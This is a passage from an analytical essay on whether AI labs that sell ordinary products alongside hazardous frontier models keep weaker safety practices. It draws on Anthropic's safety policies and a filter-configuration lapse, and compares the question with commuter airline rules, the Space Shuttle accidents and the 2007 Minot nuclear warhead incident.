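The second argument is that ordinary products can help pay for safeguards. Filters need computing power every time a customer uses the model, and good security engineers are expensive. thezvi lists two of ChatGPT's main effects as greatly increasing the capital available to OpenAI and helping to turn it into a product company. Defenders of mixed labs would stress the extra capital, while critics would stress the shift towards products.

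Anthropic's frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), makes a related argument that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This directly supports keeping up with rivals rather than selling products. But keeping up is so expensive that Anthropic could hardly do it without customers or investors who expect it to have customers.

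How much the money helps depends on what a lab has to spend it on. If a lab always spends 5% of its budget on safety and its budget grows from $1 billion to $20 billion, safety spending rises from $50 million to $1 billion, while other spending rises from $950 million to $19 billion. Some safety work, such as designing a good test for weapons knowledge, costs about the same whatever the lab's size, so the larger lab can afford far more of it. Other safety costs, such as filtering every conversation, grow with the business. If the other $19 billion buys much more dangerous models, the lab may need to spend more than $1 billion on safety to be as safe as before.

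The income also gives a lab a reason not to stop. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language in February 2026, arguing that a lab that paused alone would fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they largely accept the company's reasoning and had already doubted that it would pause.

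Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Outside those circumstances, a lab that believes its survival is good for safety can use that belief to defend almost any release. Williams and Freund suggest that a lab promise a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which would make the belief easier to check. Without such a promise, outsiders can't tell how much of a lab's growing revenue is spent on the safety of its hazardous models.

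### Applying the strictest standard to everything

A lab that builds strong protections for its most dangerous model may find it easier to use them everywhere than to maintain two systems. Anthropic's experience since 2025 supports part of this argument.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Even before these results, Anthropic had decided to apply the protections early to its next leading model, so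 that the company would be ready when they became necessary and could start improving them sooner. It kept the right to remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

The filters, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, are separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it hard to remove such a large file unnoticed. To set those limits, Anthropic had to learn how data left its internal systems. It says this improved its ability to detect and respond to threats, so a precaution for one hazardous model also helped the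 wider company.

Anthropic applied the strict standard to Claude Opus 4 but released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the looser ASL-2 standard, because Sonnet 4 had not come close to the threshold for the strict one.

Anthropic has kept the protections since then. In its July 2026 policy, it promises to maintain or improve them for any model that could give significant help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It says that the standard proved feasible and that some other companies have adopted similar filters. Its promises about the next step up are weaker than before. Anthropic used to include protection against theft by governments in its own planned standards, but now recommends it for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy set out strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if its rivals did not match them. The new policy starts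 with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will add more if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

A default safeguard also protects only where it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records of what the filters would have flagged.

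Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which marked 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A lab that kept its hazardous models separate could make the same mistake, but people who believe the strict standard already applies everywhere have less reason to look for gaps.

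Customers may get stricter protections than employees do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that generally released models come with filters, while the company is still building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with weaker ones. If selling to the public forces a lab to build safeguards it would not have built for itself, that counts in favour of selling products. But this helps with internal deployment only if the lab also uses the safeguards on its own work.

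### One level of safety for airlines

American aviation is an earlier test of a common standard. Until the mid-1990s, airliners with more than 30 seats flew under federal rules called Part 121, while smaller commuter aircraft flew under Part 135, which was less strict in some ways. *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (Moore, 1995), a research paper for Congress, traces the division to the 1960s, when commuter airlines were a small part of the industry and needed lighter rules.

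By the 1990s, many passengers began or ended a journey on a small aircraft that carried a large airline's name. They had bought one ticket, and few knew that the small aircraft flew under different rules. Several fatal commuter crashes in 1993 and 1994 made the difference in rules harder to defend.

In its March 1995 proposal, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 1995) maintained that the lighter and stricter rules gave comparable safety and differed because the aircraft and operations did. It added, however, that changes in the industry might call for stricter regulation. The case for a single standard was therefore mainly that the reasons for treating commuter flying differently no longer applied.

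The regional airlines tried to weaken the proposal, as Lopez reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The proposal affected 95 of them and called for safety officers, certified dispatchers, standard de-icing programmes and new equipment such as weather radar. In December the FAA issued the final rule, *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995), which put scheduled passenger flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats under Part 121. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had compromised on several equipment questions and allowed more time for some changes. For instance, the retirement age of 60 would not apply to about 200 regional pilots until 1999.

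Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the next two decades, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the rule. Large airlines, which had been under Part 121 all along, also became safer, and regional airlines replaced many of their small propeller aircraft with jets. The official accident rates for commuter flights before and after the change cannot be compared, because the rule moved most of the larger commuter aircraft into another category.

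The common standard did not prevent every accident. In January 2003 a 19-seat Air Midwest aircraft crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. Investigators blamed a badly adjusted control cable and a load too far back in the aircraft. A Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009 and raised concerns about pilot training and fatigue at regional airlines. Both companies were flying under Part 121, but companies under the same rules can have different habits.

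Commuter airlines are also an imperfect comparison for AI products. A crash is as deadly for a passenger in a 19-seat aircraft as for one in a jumbo jet, so it made sense to give both the same protection. But a picture editor can't do as much harm as a model like GPT-6 Cyber, and giving it full cyber safeguards would cost a lot and prevent very little. Many commuter airlines were also separate companies from the large ones, so the case is better evidence for common standards than for a shared organisation.

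### Practice and criticism

The last argument is that a separate hazardous unit would struggle to do safety work alone. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that many of the goals need people from different departments. It thinks public commitments helped bring such people together for the ASL-3 protections. The contractor episode illustrates the problem, since the gap was on platforms that Anthropic's February risk report had not considered as a source of risk.

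Isolation could also leave people out of practice. If real security alerts came twice a year on the hazardous models and 100 times a year across the whole company, an engineer who guarded only the hazardous models might go months without handling one. But drills can make up for some of this, as simulators do for pilots, and the 98 minor alerts could falsely reassure engineers, as a clean record in ordinary work can. Researchers have studied whether narrow work sharpens or dulls a skill more closely in hospitals than in AI labs.

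A shared organisation can also supply critics, because people who did not build a model may be quicker to question its safety. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised the full version to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited one to the rest, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Even a lab that wants criticism from its staff will lose some of it by restricting sensitive information.

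Outside reviewers can be more independent critics than colleagues. Anthropic requires that the outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, which would rule out an employee who owned shares. A separate unit for hazardous models could get its criticism from such reviewers, if they saw enough to be useful.

### What the view predicts

If a shared organisation strengthens safety, labs should handle hazardous models more carefully as their ordinary business grows. Critics of mixed labs expect them to become less careful. Engineers who investigate a failure in a hazardous model should also often find that a milder version had already appeared in an ordinary product and that the earlier fix still helped. If hazardous models mostly fail in new ways, as OpenAI's long-running model did, then wide use of weaker models is much less useful for safety.

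If revenue from ordinary products funds safety work, a fall in sales should soon lead to cuts in safety staff and computing, and labs with few customers should protect their dangerous models less well than labs with many. A lab whose revenue rose several times over while its hazardous models got no more testing or security would be evidence against this. If a shared organisation also spreads higher standards, safeguards that a lab built for hazardous models should spread to its other models and stay there even when no policy requires them. A lab that narrowed those safeguards whenever customers complained about blocked requests would be evidence against that claim.

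Older industries offer a test of the argument about isolation, because some have moved hazardous work into separate units and back again. If the argument is right, staff in the isolated units will have made mistakes that people elsewhere in the same organisation already knew how to avoid, and those mistakes will have become less common once the two groups worked together.

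## The view that authority and rules matter more than the product mix

People who hold the third view think safety at an AI lab depends mainly on who can stop work on a hazardous model, who pays that person, and what happens to them if they say no. They expect rigour to fall if only the people responsible for output can stop the work, whether or not the lab sells chatbots, and they think a chatbot business will do little damage if somebody else can. The view comes mainly from sociologists and engineers who study industrial accidents, most of whom were not writing about AI.

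### Where culture comes from

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that campaigns to win employees' hearts and minds seldom improve safety culture, because an organisation's culture comes from its structure.

The clearest example in Hopkins's *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"* (2018) is the railway around Sydney, where a crash in 1999 killed several people. An inquiry found that one cause was a culture of punctuality, which encouraged drivers to speed. Drivers didn't need to care about punctuality personally, because senior managers received figures on late trains twice a day, supervisors monitored drivers and penalised lateness, and many employees' only job was to keep trains on time.

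Hopkins thinks companies can build a concern for safety in the same way. After its oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP put a safety manager on the management committee of each regional business. These managers answered to more senior safety managers, and through them to the chief executive, so they could oppose the local boss without risking their careers. Hopkins reports that BP then put more emphasis on running its operations well. His evidence includes an interview with one of these managers but no accident figures.

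He also objects to treating culture as a cause. Saying that refinery workers had a culture of ignoring procedures is a useful way to group many small acts. But investigators who go on to say that the culture caused an explosion tend to blame the workers and stop asking about bonuses, supervision and badly written procedures. Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture". By his reasoning, Robinson's claim that OpenAI's culture is broken describes a problem that still needs to be explained.

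Long, who blogs about workplace safety, replies that organising is part of culture and so can't be what drives it. That is partly a dispute about words. A more practical objection is that habits can outlast a reorganisation. Hopkins would probably answer that many reorganisations leave pay, reporting lines and penalties much as they were.

### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes more exactly what authority has to do. She treats safety as a problem of control. An organisation sets limits that a dangerous process must not cross, and people at each level keep the level below within those limits. They need the power to act, up-to-date reports on the process, and a correct understanding of how it works. If any one of these is missing, an accident can happen even if every part works as its designer intended.

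Suppose a lab's safety team approves a model for use without internet access, and another team later connects the model to a web browser. The model and the browser both work properly. The safety team can still forbid dangerous uses, but it doesn't know that one has begun. Giving the team more authority would not help unless somebody also told it about the browser.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They warn that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the junior's decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted that such decisions will sometimes lose it money.

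They are similarly doubtful about appointing official critics. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the person is playing a part. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department whose stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

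Kroll and colleagues say that safety reviewers in AI typically have no veto, though they don't count the labs where this is true. Their example of a rule with real force comes from ordinary software. Engineers who keep large websites running often agree on an "error budget" with management. If the target is for a site to work 99.9% of the time, the budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of failure. Once that is used up, the engineers hold back new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but custom discourages this and requires a written review afterwards.

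The error budget works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. It also serves the company's interests, because the company loses customers when its site fails. A lab could copy the advance commitment for its hazardous models, but not the monthly quota of acceptable failures. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example regulators.

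### Systems that fail however careful the staff

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two features. One is complexity that lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Careful staff can make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them. Extra safety devices may even increase the danger, because they add parts that can interact.

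The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

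Sagan also argued that internal politics keeps organisations from learning as much as they could from near-accidents, because people who fear blame or want to protect their unit have reasons to hide or play down what happened. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and his critics can cite this as evidence that careful organisation works. Sagan replied that the record of close calls makes this look partly like luck.

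Perrow's theory implies a limit to the third view, because an independent safety authority can refuse to run a system that is too dangerous but can't make every system safe enough to run. The theory also implies that the product mix matters in itself. If a lab's hazardous and ordinary models share code, computers and settings, a harmless change to one may disable a safeguard on the other, much as a setting did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Keeping the systems apart could prevent some of these accidents even if it didn't change anyone's habits.

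### Two Space Shuttle accidents

The Space Shuttle programme had no lower-hazard line, so its two fatal accidents are a good test of the third view.

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA officials challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that NASA had required Thiokol to prove the launch was unsafe. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the later shuttle accident, also cites the commission's finding that NASA's safety system had been "silent".

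The commission wanted a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give it that authority, and the safety staff at each spaceflight centre still reported to that centre's director. In 1990, government auditors found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

The second accident began with insulating foam that came off the Shuttle's fuel tank during launch. In 1988, debris from a booster had badly damaged the shuttle Atlantis. Mission control had the crew inspect it with a camera the next day, and engineers later counted 707 marks and found a tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie behind the gap and may have stopped the heat of re-entry from burning through.

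Shuttles kept returning despite continued foam strikes. In October 2002, a large piece of foam gouged one of Atlantis's boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this was the first major debris event that managers didn't record as an in-flight anomaly. They approved the next flight partly on the grounds that foam had never caused dangerous damage. NASA's headquarters safety office reported a 99% chance that foam would not come off from the same place again. The board later found that foam had come off there on about 10% of missions. A safety office can therefore make matters worse if its analysis is poor.

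Two flights later, on 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing. Engineers asked for pictures that could have shown the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to show without them that the shuttle was in danger, much as Thiokol's engineers had had to prove that Challenger was unsafe. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The board, borrowing a phrase from Sagan, wrote that the programme had turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success".

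The board found that schedule pressure had contributed to managers missing these signals. NASA had set a date for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Grounding the shuttles after the October strike would have made NASA miss that date and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. An article on SpaceRef describes a workforce so focused on the date that NASA distributed a screen saver counting down to it. Employees who saw the countdown every day could tell that their leaders cared about the schedule, regardless of any official messages about safety.

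The structure of NASA's shuttle programme made objections unlikely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes one safety official who held four roles across the programme, his centre and headquarters, and had to assess his own work independently. The programme could also waive its own requirements. It had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 hazards in the most critical class, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but said little. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's health care safety investigator, makes the general point that staff silence reflects the system more than the character of the staff.

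A lower-hazard line could still do harm, and some of what went wrong at NASA resembles the mechanisms in the first view. The Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overruns on the Space Station. The programme also cut its mandatory inspections by more than half, partly to fit a quality standard designed for ordinary industry. Before Challenger, NASA had called the Shuttle "operational", as if it were an airliner, though it was still an experimental vehicle. A hazardous programme can pick up the standards of safer work even when the two are in separate organisations.

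### An authority with no schedule to keep

The Columbia board decided that recommending better management practices alone would not be enough. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board wanted NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the Shuttle's safety requirements and would alone be able to grant waivers. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

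An authority of this kind makes decisions as well as reviewing them. Safety staff previously had to persuade a programme manager who wanted to fly, usually with less information than the manager had, whereas under the new arrangement the manager would have to persuade them. The board's examples of such an authority included the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force.

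The board credited the Aerospace Corporation's checks with lowering the failure rate of those rockets to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the two groups of launches also differed in their rockets, owners and payloads, and the figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum. They support independent checking but don't show how much of the difference it caused.

### What the view asks of AI labs

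A lab that followed the Columbia board's advice would take decisions about hazardous models away from the people who sell or build them. Someone whose budget and promotion didn't depend on launches would decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold, and would have to approve any exception to the safeguards and any release or internal deployment. The developers would have to show that the model was safe enough. That person could still work alongside the chatbot team, because this view only requires their authority to be separate.

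A safety office's independence would be harder to arrange at an AI lab than at NASA. Congress funds NASA, so headquarters can pay for a safety office without selling anything. A lab's safety office depends on money from sales or investors, whichever department controls its budget, and its staff may own shares in the company. Direct funding from the company's board would protect them from product managers who want to release sooner, but their budget could still be cut in a bad year.

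Outsiders also need a way to check that the authority is real. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. It argues that risk comes from how a lab's software, hardware and management work together, and that a model can do harm even if the lab never releases it. Auditors would therefore interview staff and see confidential records of how the company makes decisions and divides its computing power. They could then compare the official account of a release with what the safety team remembers.

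The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to move soon to the second level, where auditors would have more access and look more broadly at the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

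Auditors who depend on the lab for their fees would be in much the same position as the safety offices at NASA's centres. The proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors, and research into other ways of paying auditors. Even a fully independent auditor can only report that a safety team has no power to stop a launch, and somebody else would have to give the team that power.

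### Whether authority lasts

Supporters of the first view can accept most of this and still think that the product mix matters. Leaders create a safety authority, choose its head and set its budget. If their attention moves to a growing business in ordinary products, they may let the authority weaken without deciding to. Hopkins himself says that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders, and that those priorities often depend on public opinion and regulators.

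NASA's history after Challenger gives the reply only limited support. The old problems had returned by 2003, but NASA had never given its safety office the authority that the Rogers Commission recommended, so the case mostly shows what happens when that authority is weak. The evidence from three years after the Columbia accident is more informative. NASA was again under pressure to fly, this time to finish the station by 2010, and had again delivered a redesigned fuel tank before completing its tests, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* on Space.com.

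In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching Discovery because foam might damage the shuttle. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely in July. They had objected openly and their objection had reached the top, a clear improvement on 2003, but they still could not stop the launch. NASA flew the Shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, though that is too few flights to show that the risk had fallen very far.

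The Shuttle's history can't show whether an ordinary business adds to the pressure on a safety authority. That requires evidence from mixed organisations where an independent authority could actually stop the work. If the third view is right, these organisations should stay about as rigorous as purely hazardous ones whose safety authorities have the same powers, even as their ordinary business grows. If the first view is right, the safety authority should gradually lose funding, rank or disputes as that business grows, and faster than in purely hazardous organisations.

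A lab could collect much of the necessary evidence by counting how often its safety staff objected to a launch, how often leaders upheld the objection, and how many exceptions it granted to its own rules. A fall in objections would be ambiguous, since the models might have become safer or the staff might have given up. The evidence of erosion would be stronger if objections stayed common while leaders overruled a growing share of them, particularly if this began when a new product started selling well and no rival was close to a launch.

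## Does a shared organisation neglect its hazardous part? Bombers and missiles in the US Air Force

In August 2007 a US Air Force bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it. The crew belonged to a force that spent most of its time on conventional missions. The Air Force also had missile units, and the Navy had submarines, that did only nuclear work. The investigations after the flight therefore allow a comparison between mixed and dedicated units that looked after similar weapons for the same government in the same years. AI labs can't yet provide such a comparison.

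### How six live warheads left Minot

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff at Minot replaced each missile's nuclear warhead with a dummy, and a B-52 bomber then flew the missiles south 12 at a time, six under each wing on a frame called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, traces the mistake to a late change of plan.

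For the flight on 30 August, Minot's munitions staff decided to send a different pylon because some parts in its missiles were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day. Staff therefore removed the warheads from the replacement pylon's missiles, but the transport crew collected the originally planned pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

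Four groups then had to check what was inside the missiles: the crew that opened the storage building, the team that towed the missiles out, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft, and the flight crew. Live and dummy missiles look alike from the outside, so each group had to look through a small window in each missile. None of them did this properly. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's university, reports that the B-52's radar navigator looked at one missile, which happened to be on the pylon with dummies, and assumed that the rest were the same.

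After a flight of more than 1,400 miles, the bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. A handling crew there finally followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin says in *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the incident, that nobody noticed the warheads were missing for over 36 hours. He says each was about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that in bad weather the pilots might have jettisoned the missiles without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. An Air Force general agreed that about 25 people had failed to do something their duties required.

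Four checks protect much less when every group expects dummy warheads, as everyone at Minot did. If each group missed a live warhead once in 100 times (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it once in 100 million times. But if the shared expectation led each group to skip its check nine times out of ten, all four would skip their checks about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Adding a fifth group with the same expectation would only reduce this to 59%.

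### How the handling rules had slipped

The crews' omissions followed years of small changes in how Minot and other bomber bases handled nuclear weapons. The main ones were these:

| Step | Earlier practice | Practice by August 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the storage building | Took about 45 minutes, and nothing else happened until it was finished | Ran while another crew hitched the missiles to the towing vehicle |
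| Marking the dummies | Placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it | A sheet of paper, 8 by 10 inches, somewhere on the pylon |
| Handing over the missiles | Each crew checked serial numbers and signed a formal document | Dropped for bomber weapons, kept for the warheads of land-based missiles |
| Storage | Live and dummy missiles kept apart | Live and dummy missiles in the same building |

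The first three rows come from the Defense Science Board and the last from Spencer and colleagues. They found that the Air Force had banned mixed storage until at least 1992, but they found no record of when the ban ended.

Each change saved time or space, and some had a sensible reason. The Air Force explained that crews regularly drove missile warheads off the base to launch sites, whereas bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises. Signing for every weapon might well seem excessive if it would be back in the same building that evening. But the Air Force did not restore the signature requirement when it later began flying the bombers' missiles to another state.

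No written rule covered how to mark the dummies, so the cones and placards depended on custom. The remaining rules were also ambiguous. Checklists required crews to "verify" the payload, but some crews didn't think this meant they had to look at it. The board found similar confusion among other crews it interviewed, so it is hard to blame the incident on a few careless people at Minot. It also found that nobody above the wing, the main unit at a base, had properly reviewed the changes.

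Staff simplified a hazardous procedure step by step without assessing the combined risk, which is close to what people who worry about mixed AI labs predict. However, the board doesn't show that crews copied their shortcuts from the handling of ordinary bombs. Crews could have developed them independently because they rarely moved nuclear weapons and never had an accident.

The investigators also disagree about whether everyone broke the rules. According to the board, the same checklist applied to these missiles whatever they contained, so a crew that expected dummies still had to check. Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief did not have to check on a flight that everyone thought was non-nuclear. If they are right, at least one person followed a looser procedure that was meant for harmless loads and failed because this load was nuclear.

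Inspectors did not notice the slippage. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), the first of two reports by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, records that units passed all nine nuclear safety inspections in the 2006 fiscal year and all nine in 2007, the year of the flight. The inspectors' average experience of nuclear work had fallen from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 in 2007. Even "no-notice" inspections came with 72 hours' warning, compared with less than an hour during the Cold War. A unit with three days to prepare could show inspectors its best behaviour, so a pass was weak evidence of how it worked day to day.

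### Bombers, missiles and submarines

Until 1992 the Air Force kept its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles in Strategic Air Command, whose main job was nuclear war. When it abolished that command, the bombers went to Air Combat Command, which mostly ran fighters, and the missiles ended up in Air Force Space Command. Both forces then belonged to organisations with other priorities, but the missile wings still had only a nuclear mission, while the bomber wings also had a conventional one.

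| Force | Other work of the unit | Main business of the parent organisation | What investigators reported in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 bombers | Conventional missions, which took up most of the crews' time | Fighters and conventional war | Weakened procedures and confusion about the rules |
| Land-based missiles | None | Space | Close attention to the nuclear mission, but too few staff |
| Missile submarines | None | Naval operations of all kinds | Little change since the Cold War, and enough staff |

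B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically told the Defense Science Board that nuclear work took 5% to 20% of their time. These are estimates from interviews, but the training programme supports them. In 1992, 10 of a bomber crew's 12 training flights were for nuclear missions. By 2007, the course for new B-52 crews included only one nuclear simulator session and no nuclear flights, and its instructors weren't qualified for nuclear work. A new crew could spend 120 days in Guam on conventional duty before it qualified for the nuclear role.

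An experienced B-52 commander told the board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." People who think this way will probably put more effort into the conventional mission, because results win wars and earn promotions. The board concluded that bomber units had come to treat nuclear weapons as props for an exercise in which they took some out of storage, loaded them, unloaded them and put them back.

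The board found that the missile wings, by contrast, had stayed "tightly focused" on their mission. Their crews were on alert with live weapons every day and still signed for each warhead by serial number.

In the Navy, a technical organisation called Strategic Systems Programs looked after submarine missiles. Led by a rear admiral, it had no other main task and had changed little since 1957. The Schlesinger task force's second report, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission* (2008), found that the Navy had kept its commitment to nuclear work despite some "fraying around the edges".

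The Navy had not looked after all its nuclear weapons equally well, though. It also had a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, designed for attack submarines that spent their time on other missions. The Secretary of Defense had told the Navy several times to maintain this missile until it had a successor, but the Navy had not done what was necessary. This resembles the difference between missiles and bombers in the Air Force, although the Navy seems to have been trying to save money on a weapon it no longer wanted, rather than handling it carelessly.

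Investigators found the missile wings more attentive than the bomber units, although both belonged to an organisation that also did ordinary work. This suggests that a unit's own daily work affects how careful it is more than the rest of the organisation's work does. An AI lab that wanted to apply this would give its hazardous models to people with no other job, which is a much smaller change than moving that work to another company.

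### The disappearance of senior nuclear posts

The units also differed in who supervised them. The Defense Science Board looked for the most senior person in each organisation whose main daily work was nuclear, and compared 1990 with 2007:

| Organisation | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officer | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
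| Navy headquarters staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civil servant |
| Joint command for nuclear forces | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force command that supplied the bombers | Four-star general | Colonel |

The head of Strategic Air Command held both of the four-star posts in 1990. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the fall in attention, because it leaves out a general who has three responsibilities besides nuclear weapons, even if he spends much of his week on nuclear weapons. Still, the joint command had spread its nuclear work across 24 offices, and the head of one would have struggled to get a four-star general to listen.

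Demotion at headquarters can't by itself explain what happened at Minot. Posts on the Navy's headquarters staff were demoted about as far as those in the Air Force, but the submarine force stayed careful. The bombers also lacked a headquarters above the wing that concentrated on their nuclear work. The next level up, 8th Air Force, had no daily responsibility for B-52 operations, training or maintenance, and 13 of the 31 posts in its nuclear component were empty. The joint command for nuclear forces had no B-52s under its control. The missile wings, by contrast, answered to 20th Air Force, which did only nuclear work and whose commander had added an annual inspection.

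This supports the view that authority matters more than the mix of work. But the missile wings had both dedicated crews and a commander who could enforce standards, so the comparison doesn't show which kept them careful.

The Schlesinger task force summed up what had happened to the Air Force's nuclear work since the Cold War in five trends:

1. Nuclear missions became part of organisations that mainly did something else.
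2. The Air Force put overwhelming emphasis on conventional operations.
3. It gave daily nuclear work to people of lower rank.
4. It valued the nuclear mission, and the people who carried it out, less than before.
5. No single command argued for the money that nuclear forces needed.

The first two describe mixing directly. The others could happen in an organisation with only one mission if its leaders lost interest, though competition from other work makes them more likely. For example, between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience had promotion rates 1% to 14% below those of their non-nuclear colleagues. This fits the prediction that able people in a mixed organisation will avoid the hazardous side. But missile officers had poor prospects too. Many moved to space jobs after their first tour, and those who stayed were less likely to reach senior rank. If poor career prospects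 were enough to cause careless handling, the missile wings should have shown more of it.

### Was mixing the cause?

The Cold War had ended, and any organisation might pay less attention to a mission that its country considers less urgent. The Defense Science Board lists eight changes behind the decline:

- the end of the Cold War
- smaller nuclear forces
- responsibility scattered among many offices
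- the abolition of Strategic Air Command
- new non-nuclear missions for nuclear forces and their joint command
- repeated cuts to headquarters staff
- the lack of any major programme to modernise nuclear forces
- the demands of several military operations at once

Only the new missions are clearly a case of mixing nuclear work with other work. The military operations are also a case of mixing for the bombers, which flew in several of these wars. Abolishing Strategic Air Command and scattering its responsibilities are partly cases of mixing, because they put nuclear work under people with other priorities. The remaining four changes would have happened to a purely nuclear air force as well. The board doesn't say how much each change contributed, but it says that many of them were reasonable and that the damage came from their combined effect.

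Comparing the two forces helps with this problem. The end of the Cold War, the smaller arsenal and the staff cuts affected both missiles and bombers, so they can't easily explain why one force slipped further than the other.

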